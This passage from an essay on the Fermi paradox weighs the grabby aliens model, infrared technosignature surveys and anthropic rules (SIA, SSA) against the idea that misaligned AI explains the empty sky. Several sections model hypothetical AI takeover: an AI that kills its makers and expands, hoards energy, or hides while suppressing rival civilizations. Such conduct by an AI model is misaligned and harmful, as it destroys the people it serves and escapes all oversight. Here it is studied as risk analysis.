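The effect of expansion speed is easy to calculate in a static universe. Suppose a civilization started expanding some time ago at speed v. Its light now fills a sphere with radius c times the elapsed time, and its territory fills a smaller sphere inside, with radius v times that time. Observers can see the civilization coming only if they are in the part of the larger sphere that it has not yet occupied, which is 1 − (v/c)³ of the volume.

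The last column of the table gives the chance that observers who have not been overrun would see an empty sky, assuming that an average of three expanding civilizations would have started at random places in our past light cone.

| Expansion speed | Lit region not yet occupied | Warning time from 100 million light years away | Chance of an empty sky if nobody has overrun us |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 87.5% | 100 million years | 7% |
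| 0.9c | 27% | 11 million years | 44% |
| 0.99c | 3% | 1 million years | 91% |

If we ignore the fact that Earth has not been overrun, the chance that no civilization began expanding in our past light cone is 5 percent, whatever the expansion speed. Faster expansion only means that more of the civilizations we would otherwise see have already reached Earth, leaving no one here to observe them. Nearly all remaining observers see an empty sky, even in a universe full of fast expanders.

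This affects the earlier likelihood calculation, which counted being overrun as a possible outcome for us. With ten civilizations, m at 0.9 and a at 0.5, silence favoured the lower risk of misalignment by 147,000 to one. If we instead take it as given that nobody has overrun us, and assume that any civilizations that expand do so at 0.99c, each civilization leaves an empty sky with probability (1 − x)/(1 − 0.97x), where x = dm + (1 − d)a. The probability that all ten do so is 0.71 if d is 0.1 and 0.19 if d is 0.9, so the ratio falls to about 4. Whether we may take our survival as given depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed.

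Strictly speaking, premise 4 still holds. Light from an expansion that started in our past light cone has already reached us, so the expansion must be either visible or here if it changes how its territory looks. In the model, the civilizations that fill nearly half of the universe started outside our past light cone. Premise 1, the claim that there were many civilizations inside it, is the one that fails.

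Commenters argued over the same effect in 2012, under the LessWrong post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. One imagined probes traveling at 99.9 percent of the speed of light, which would cross the galaxy about a century behind their own light. Since a young civilization might have less than 200 years between becoming detectable and building a superintelligence, hardly any civilization would see the probes before they arrived. Another commenter replied that this does not solve the paradox, because if civilizations were common and expanded that fast, they would have taken nearly everything long ago, and almost all civilizations with empty skies would have lived much earlier in cosmic history than we do.

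The objection is strong if civilizations could arise at a steady rate for billions of years, but weaker if there are many hard steps, because then few arise early. With six hard steps (n = 6), more than 98 percent of the chances in any period that starts at the Big Bang fall in its second half, so the universe fills up late and a civilization like ours need not be unusually late. In one worked example from Hanson and colleagues, with n = 12 and an expansion speed of 0.75c, half of all grabby civilizations start between 13.5 and 16 billion years after the Big Bang. The birth rate also has to be low, because late observers are possible with one origin per million galaxies but not with one per galaxy. Fast expansion therefore cannot explain why we see no colonizers if the Milky Way produces many civilizations that would colonize it.

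### What the model implies about AI

The model does not specify whether a grabby civilization is run by its founders or by an AI that killed them. This affects how we should interpret p, the chance that a quiet civilization gives rise to a grabby one.

The model fixes the number of grabby civilizations, so the number of quiet ones depends on p. If p is one in ten, there are ten quiet civilizations for every grabby one, or about one per 100,000 galaxies. Hanson and colleagues calculate how low p would have to be for us to expect company, taking n = 6 and assuming that a quiet civilization lasts a million years:

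- below about 10⁻³, to expect even one other quiet civilization active along our past light cone, where a telescope could in principle catch it;
- below about 10⁻⁴, to expect that one has ever existed in our galaxy;
- below about 10⁻⁷, to expect that one is active in our galaxy now.

They present the hope of hearing from neighbours as conflicting with optimism about our own future, because it requires believing that almost no civilization at our stage ever expands. Most people seem to expect better odds for humanity. In a Twitter poll by one member of the team, the median estimate of our chance of expanding was about 40 percent.

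But a high p does not guarantee that humanity will survive. In the notation used earlier, p is roughly dm + (1 − d)a, if m and a now stand for the chances of expanding at all. With the earlier values of 0.9 and 0.5, p is 0.54 if d is 0.1 and 0.86 if d is 0.9, so it is higher when nearly every species loses control. Both values are hundreds of times above the highest threshold, so we should expect the same lack of neighbours in either case.

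We would learn more from a very low p, though most of it would be bad news. If astronomers found a living civilization elsewhere in the Milky Way, the model would imply that fewer than about one in ten million such civilizations ever becomes grabby. Expanding misaligned AIs and expanding aligned civilizations would then both be extremely rare. Something else would be stopping nearly all civilizations from expanding, possibly including AIs that destroy their makers but never expand themselves.

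### Searches for galaxies at work

All of this assumes that a grabby civilization changes how its territory looks. The most general reason to expect a change is thermodynamic, since most of the energy in the starlight a civilization collects ends up as heat, however it is used. A galaxy full of solar collectors should therefore look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked for such galaxies among about 100,000 that the WISE space telescope had resolved. None turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 were bright enough for the figure to exceed 50 percent. Dust heated by newborn stars gives off similar infrared light, so it could explain even these 50 without any alien engineering.

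Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set much lower limits for 19,617 nearby galaxies. They calculated the most waste heat each galaxy could be emitting by treating all its light in two infrared bands as potentially artificial. At most about one galaxy in 6,000 could be turning an amount of starlight equal to 21 percent or more of the Milky Way's total into heat at around room temperature.

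Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) object in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* that this method cannot identify a candidate because it never separates waste heat from the natural glow of stars and dust. The method also excludes galaxies whose colours suggest intense star formation or a feeding black hole, though a galaxy-wide civilization could have the same colours. Huang and colleagues had already tested the effect of this exclusion and found almost the same limits when they included those galaxies.

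Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 galaxies, using data in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. To test the method, they added artificial waste heat to the data and checked whether they could recover it. They could detect a civilization that used 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in an old, quiet galaxy, but in a spiral that was still forming stars, it would have to use about 20 percent. They found no such civilizations, but because the sample was small, they could conclude only that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have a civilization that captures a quarter of the starlight.

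The galaxy M77 shows how easily a search for alien waste heat could go wrong. When Curtis and colleagues included waste heat in their model, the best fit had 18 percent of the galaxy's starlight being converted into it. But the excess was strongest at the centre, where hot dust surrounds a feeding black hole, and masking the centre cut the estimate roughly in half.

Other methods cover more galaxies but test for something narrower. A 2016 search that Curtis and colleagues review covered about three million galaxies but could detect only those completely enclosed by very cold screens. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies emits artificial radio signals with a total power comparable to a whole galaxy's.

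These numbers are weaker evidence for premise 5 than they seem, because the galaxies are not independent trials. A civilization that spreads at half the speed of light would take over whole neighbourhoods of galaxies, so a survey of 20,000 nearby ones may amount to only a few independent trials. The typical galaxy in the sample of Huang and colleagues is also about 270 million light years away, and a civilization expanding from there at 0.99c would be visible from Earth for less than three million years before it arrived. The surveys are better at ruling out civilizations that fill one galaxy and stop.

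They also miss modest users of energy. Curtis and colleagues estimate that an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, could confidently detect humanity with their method only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light years of the Sun. An AI that wants as much energy as possible would eventually reach that threshold, but one that needs only a few stars in each galaxy might never reach it.

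### Expansion that leaves no mark

A civilization might also hide on purpose, either from possible rivals or to study young species that would be worth less to it if it interfered. It might let life develop in its territory and step in only when a potential competitor emerged. In that case, we could be living in alien territory now, premise 4 would be false, and the filter would lie ahead of us, because the hidden civilization would not let us expand.

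As with other kinds of restraint, one defiant faction could end the secrecy. But a majority that already held the surrounding stars could catch such a faction, and the first civilization to expand could enforce secrecy across an enormous region. Secrecy would therefore require the first species to choose it and keep to it for billions of years, but would not require every species to make the same choice. How much a misaligned AI would give up by hiding depends on its goal. A paperclip maximizer would have to leave nearly all its raw material untouched, while an AI that cared mainly about its own safety might accept that.

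If territories looked only slightly different from empty space, the grabby model would mostly still work, but we could no longer infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky. Hanson and colleagues suggest astronomers could then look for the borders, which should appear as long circular arcs across the sky.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that expansion would be quiet for a different reason. The small, slow probes it describes would give off almost no waste heat, so the failure of infrared surveys to find any is little evidence against them. But even at 1 percent of the speed of light, the probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. If each one built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years, and some should have reached the Solar System. The paper concludes that probably no old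 civilization within reach of us ever developed self-sustaining industry in space, and it places the filter before that stage.

This moves the test from distant galaxies to our surroundings, where we have less evidence. The paper calls searches for alien artifacts underdeveloped and recommends looking on the Moon, among the asteroids and in stable orbits. A dead 10-kilogram probe in any of these places could easily have escaped notice. Until someone searches them properly, the absence of known artifacts is much stronger evidence against a Solar System full of active machines than against a few old ones.

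### If expansion could outrun light

At the speed of light, the visible share 1 − (v/c)³ falls to zero, and no one sees an expansion coming. If an AI could travel faster than light, it could reach places before its light did. The first misaligned AI anywhere might then take the whole universe within a short time, and no new civilization would arise. All observers would belong to the first civilization or to one that arose at almost the same time, and they would see an empty sky. On this view, AI doom does explain the silence, and a species would see an empty sky like ours shortly before it released the AI that took the universe.

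The argument assumes faster-than-light travel, which would require physics that nobody has found. Under relativity, such travel would in general also make it possible to send signals into the past. The universe may also be so large that even exponential growth could not fill it. The larger it is, the more surprising it would be if nobody had reached our stage in the 13.8 billion years before us, so the argument also requires an extremely strong early filter. Even if all this were true, the silence would not show that the AI was misaligned, since an aligned civilization could travel just as fast.

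## What our own existence adds to the evidence

Two rules dominate the debate over how to reason from one's own existence, and they disagree sharply about how much company we should expect.

### Two rules and a coin toss

Mark Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* explains the problem with an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is in a numbered room, and you wake up in one of the rooms.

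The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each hypothesis by the number of people who could be you if it were true. So tails is a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the odds return to even, because both outcomes put ten people there.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who actually exist. Heads and tails are equally likely before you look at your room number. A low number then makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone has a low number after heads but only one person in a hundred does after tails.

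The SSA answer is a small version of the classic doomsday argument, which uses birth order instead of room numbers. If humanity has a long future, we were born unusually early, so its future is probably short. SIA cancels this argument but has a problem of its own. If two physical theories fit the data equally well and one implies a trillion times as many observers, a follower of SIA should be almost certain of that theory before anyone runs an experiment. SSA's weakness is that someone has to choose the reference class, the group from which we count as a random pick.

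### Grace's three worlds

Hanson had long used SIA to reject the doomsday argument. Then Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) showed that combining SIA with the Great Filter produces a new doomsday argument. Grace compares three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world and between life and intelligence in the second, so only one planet in each reaches our stage. In the third, the filter comes between our stage and space colonization, so all three planets reach our stage. If the worlds start out equally likely, SIA weights them 1, 1 and 3, which gives the late-filter world a probability of 3/5.

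Hanson reported the result in a post titled *Very Bad News*. He wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve humanity's refuges. He also repeated Grace's caveat that the real filter may consist of many steps spread over many planets.

The shift can be very large with realistic numbers. Suppose the whole filter is a factor of 10^22. If half of it, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead, then 10^11 times as many civilizations reach our stage as if none of it did. That is enough to overcome prior odds of a billion to one against half the filter lying ahead.

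In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace explains why SIA cancels the classic doomsday argument but supports the filter argument. In the classic argument, we know how many people share our position and are unsure only how many come later. In the filter argument, we are also unsure how many share our position. Suppose one world has one civilization at our stage, another has three, and both have nine later ones. Civilizations like ours make up 1/10 of the first world and 3/12 of the second, so SSA favours the second by 2.5 to 1. SIA multiplies each share by the world's total population, which raises the ratio to 3 to 1. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter* (2010), examined three anthropic principles and found that two reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the effect of the third, SSA, depends on the parameters.

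Finding ourselves on Earth favours a late filter over an early one, even though we know which planet we are on. Suppose an early filter leaves life on one planet in four and a late filter leaves it on all four. The chance that Earth is inhabited is then 1/4 with the early filter and 1 with the late one, so our existence here favours the late filter by four to one. The LessWrong post *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* objected that the number of civilizations seems irrelevant because only one of them lives on Earth, but its author later withdrew the objection.

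Stuart Armstrong raised a harder problem in *SIA won't doom you*. The result depends on which worlds one compares, because a large world with an early filter can hold as many civilizations at our stage as a small world with a late one. With suitable priors, SIA leaves the odds of a late filter unchanged or lowers them. Grace replied that, among worlds of any given size, SIA still favours the late filter, and that the same trick could block many ordinary updates unrelated to SIA. Another commenter saw no reason to expect early filters in larger worlds. These replies seem right for the simple model. But Armstrong also described a case they do not cover. SIA also favours a world in which life starts late everywhere and meets no filter, so the galaxy is now full of civilizations at our stage and none of them are doomed.

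### A fourth world, with expanding AI

Grace's diagram has no world in which misaligned AI expands. Suppose we add one in which all three planets reach our stage and each then builds such an AI. Before we account for what we see in the sky, SIA weights the four worlds 1, 1, 3 and 3, so the new world has a probability of 3/8, the same as the late-filter world.

An empty sky changes this because, if civilizations on the other two planets had a head start, we would either see their AIs or already have been overrun by them. That rules out the fourth world and returns the probability of the late-filter world to 3/5. If we might be the first of the three civilizations, one of the fourth world's planets still counts, so the weights are 1, 1, 3 and 1. Expanding AI then has a probability of 1/6 and the late filter 1/2.

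SIA therefore favours a quiet doom, in which civilizations end without sending anything into space. It lowers the probability of expansion by misaligned AI, because that expansion removes observers like us, and it lowers the probability of expansion under a civilization's control by just as much for the same reason.

In the discussion of fast expansion, silence favoured a low risk of misalignment by 147,000 to one if there were exactly ten other civilizations, but by only about four to one if we also took our survival for granted. By the same counting, SIA supports the larger figure, because every place that an expansion overruns is one fewer place for someone like us. SSA, applied to civilizations that exist at our date, supports the smaller one, because overrun places contain nobody we could have been. Both figures depend on the assumption of ten other civilizations, and we don't know the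 actual number.

### How far SIA lowers the chance of expansion

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, treat that number as unknown. In their model, civilizations at our stage arise at random places at a rate set by γ. A fraction p of them goes on to expand in all directions at speed v. (Olson and Ord write q for this fraction.) The share of space that remains free today is

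e^(−γpv³s),

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe and of planet formation. The number of civilizations in our position is proportional to γ times this share, and SIA weights each combination of γ, p and v by that number.

The prior for γ is log-uniform over a range that could run from 10^−100 to 10^10, so every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely. Its density is proportional to 1/γ, which cancels the factor γ in the SIA weight. Integrating the remaining term over γ gives 1/(pv³s), so SIA divides the prior for p by p and the prior for v by v³. For example, if someone's prior for p is uniform from 1 to 100 percent, SIA lowers their median from about 50 percent to 10 percent.

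The effect on estimates of speed is even stronger. Under SIA, someone undecided between a practical limit of 10 percent and one of 90 percent of the speed of light becomes 99.9 percent sure of the lower one. A perfect survey that finds no expanding civilizations would fully reverse this shift, since slow expanders should have been easy to see. But it would not change the estimate of p, because a lower γ explains an empty survey just as well as a lower p does. Under these assumptions, silence adds no evidence about p beyond what our existence in unoccupied space already provides.

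Olson and Ord conclude that SIA raises every independent risk that all civilizations face on the way to expansion. If a civilization must survive and then choose to expand, SIA lowers the chance of each. As a partial test, they suggest that if very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, that would count against SIA and the pessimism about survival that comes with it.

The result also applies to d, the chance that advanced AI turns out misaligned. As before, m and a are the chances that misaligned AI and aligned civilizations expand, so p is proportional to dm + (1 − d)a. Suppose we begin with even odds between d = 0.1 and d = 0.9. Dividing by p gives:

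| Misaligned AI expands (m) | Aligned civilization expands (a) | Belief in d = 0.9 after applying SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 89% |

These shifts are much larger than when we assumed an even chance that nobody else existed, because SIA makes it very unlikely that we are alone. But their direction still depends on which kind of civilization is more likely to expand.

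### Cook's model

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares the rules within one detailed model. The model has eight uncertain parameters, including the number and difficulty of hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and the fraction of civilizations that become grabby. Cook uses three sets of priors. The middle set, called balanced, gives a median of about one civilization per volume the size of the observable universe. The evidence is that we appeared about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of roughly 5.5 billion years and see no grabby civilizations.

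| Rule | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe, balanced prior | Range over the three priors |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | below 0.1% | below 0.1% in all three |
| SSA, civilizations at our stage | 85% | 64–92% |
| SSA, all observers | 89% | 68–95% |

The same priors and observations thus lead to near certainty of company under one rule and probable solitude under the other.

Among a million simulated worlds, the one that fits best under SIA has about 7,000 grabby civilizations per observable-universe volume. In that world, they already hold 22 percent of space, and we should expect to wait about 1.5 billion years before seeing one. Only 2.5 percent of civilizations at our stage ever become grabby, which Cook describes as an example of Grace's doomsday argument.

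The SSA result contradicts the 2021 grabby aliens model, even though that model implicitly uses SSA over civilizations at our stage. Hanson and colleagues argued that humanity looks implausibly early unless grabby civilizations impose a deadline. Cook finds that a simpler explanation is more likely under SSA, in which planets of long-lived stars are not habitable, or there are few hard steps, or both. In that case, humanity is not especially early, and no deadline is needed.

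Cook also argues that the 2021 paper switches reference classes. It treats us as typical of civilizations on planets with a lifetime like Earth's to estimate the number of hard steps, but compares us with civilizations on all planets to show that we are early. Several hard steps are plausible in the narrower class, but we are not particularly early in it. In the wider class, the date we appeared favours a single hard step if long-lived planets are habitable.

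Hanson answered in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. He agreed that few hard steps or short-lived planets would also explain our date, and pointed out that the 2021 paper had allowed for both. But he objected that Cook's priors favour these explanations. Their medians for the number of hard steps are 0, 1 and 3, and their median for the longest habitable period is about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion. Without a deadline, a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is at least 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization, so our being on a short-lived planet is strong evidence that long-lived ones aren't habitable. A deadline removes most of this advantage, so our being on a short-lived planet is then much weaker evidence against habitable long-lived ones.

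Cook responded that a deadline only partly explains why we find ourselves on Earth. Suppose planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 billion. A planet that is habitable throughout has three times as long as Earth to produce a civilization, and with six hard steps it is 729 times as likely to do so. Our location is therefore still unusual, unless the deadline comes much sooner.

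Hanson is right that the priors matter, but a more generous prior does not by itself restore the 2021 result. Cook tried one that gave only a 0.3 percent chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. Under SSA, this chance rose to 55 percent, and the chance that we are alone was 58 percent. But Cook agrees that SSA would make grabby civilizations in our future likely if we were certain that planets of long-lived stars could support advanced life. Under SSA, the dispute therefore depends largely on whether red dwarf planets are habitable, which astronomers can investigate. Under SIA, grabby civilizations are almost certain either way.

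### Why are we not grabby aliens?

*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta, 2023) uses the reasoning behind the earliness argument to challenge that argument's conclusion. If grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers should live in them, but we do not. By the same reasoning, this should surprise us even more than the fact that we do not orbit a red dwarf.

We could leave the inhabitants of grabby civilizations out of the reference class because we know we are not among them. The same reasoning would also exclude observers who orbit red dwarfs, and then there would be no earliness left to explain. Barta considers another possibility, that the things that expand are not observers. They might be automated probes, or machines that behave intelligently but experience nothing.

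One of the few arguments from our own existence that favour an expanding misaligned AI comes from *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, a LessWrong post. It suggests that most civilizations soon create, by accident, an AI with goals of its own, which then eliminates all sentience and hoards the available energy. Most sentient beings would then live in young civilizations, as we do. Under SSA over all sentient observers, our position is therefore much more likely if this happens than if civilizations go on to have trillions of happy descendants. But the same reasoning equally favours any other future with few later observers, such as one in which a nuclear war ends all life on Earth. The argument also requires that the AI is not sentient and creates no sentient minds.

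### Simulated observers

SIA counts everyone who might be us, including people in computer simulations. A civilization that filled its region of space could simulate enormous numbers of people. Cook cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, could simulate 10^29 human lives per second. Using a hundred-quadrillionth of that capacity for one second would simulate about a trillion lives, roughly as many as might be lived on Earth before humanity expands.

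Xu, whose post draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that this undercuts Grace's conclusion. An expanding civilization might simulate a trillion times as many observers in our position as would arise naturally in a universe of doomed civilizations. If so, SIA would favour expansion with simulations by a trillion to one. It would imply that we are probably simulated, and it would give us no strong reason to expect a late filter outside the simulation. Neither Xu nor Shulman endorses SIA. They argue that people who accept its extreme conclusion about the filter have no principled way to reject its extreme conclusion about simulations.

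Readers of the post replied with two reasons to expect doom after all. If we assume that we are not simulated, the simulated observers no longer count and Grace's argument applies again. If we are simulated, our world will probably end early, because simulating a short history on one planet takes much less computation than simulating a civilization spread across galaxies. The first reply is correct, but it matters only to someone who has a reason to assume we are not simulated, since SIA makes it overwhelmingly likely that we are. In the second, doom comes from somebody switching off the simulation, which has nothing to do with how hard it is to align AI. That reply even requires a successful expansion somewhere, whether by an aligned civilization or by an AI that took over from its makers.

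### Two meanings of doom

Commenters on Cook's report distinguished two outcomes that people often call doom: intelligence never leaves Earth, or a misaligned AI takes over Earth and then expands. A paperclip maximizer would probably become grabby, so the second outcome counts as successful expansion in Cook's model, even though everyone on Earth dies.

In Cook's best-fitting world, only 2.5 percent of civilizations expand, so at most 2.5 percent fall to a misaligned AI that expands. The other 97.5 percent never expand, whether because of war, disease, choice or an AI that stays at home. If misaligned AIs expand 90 percent of the time, fewer than 3 percent of civilizations build one. SIA can therefore make someone very pessimistic about humanity's future but much less worried about a misaligned AI that expands across galaxies.

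### Wagers instead of probabilities

Some writers avoid choosing between SIA and SSA by asking how we should act. Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) starts from the idea that, in a large enough universe, exact copies of us face the same choice and decide the same way. Suppose one hypothesis puts civilizations at one per 10^20 stars and another at one per 10^30. The first implies 10^10 times as many copies of us, so if we care about the total good that all of them do, our decision matters 10^10 times as much if the first hypothesis is true. We should then act as if civilizations are common, whatever probability we assign to that. The absence of visible aliens limits how common we can suppose they are, because one civilization per 10^10 stars would mean about a trillion in the observable universe.

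Finnveden estimates that if humanity ever expands, others will on average have colonized 95 percent of the reachable universe before we get there. Cook reaches a similar conclusion for people who value total welfare. But those who value average welfare should act as if we are probably alone, because our share of all resources would then be largest.

The wager also removes SIA's support for doom. SIA favours a low p, the fraction of civilizations at our stage that expand, because more civilizations then reach our stage. But Cook assumes that our decisions matter mainly if our civilization expands. That happens in a fraction p of cases, so the factor of p cancels the 1/p from SIA. In Cook's model, about 90 percent of civilizations at our stage become grabby in the world that matters most to a total utilitarian, compared with 2.5 percent in the world that fits best.

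The table compares the effects of each approach.

| Approach | Rare life | A quiet end before expansion | Expanding misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, without simulations | Much less likely | More likely | Less likely, as is expansion by aligned civilizations |
| SIA, with simulations | Much less likely | No strong shift outside the simulation | More likely if it would simulate people like us |
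| SSA, civilizations at our stage | No penalty | No change in Grace's three worlds | Little change, unless planets of long-lived stars are habitable; expansion of either kind then becomes more likely |
| SSA, all observers | No penalty | More likely, because few observers come later | More likely if it has no experiences and creates no observers; otherwise less likely |
| Wager on total welfare | Act as if false | No extra weight | No extra weight |
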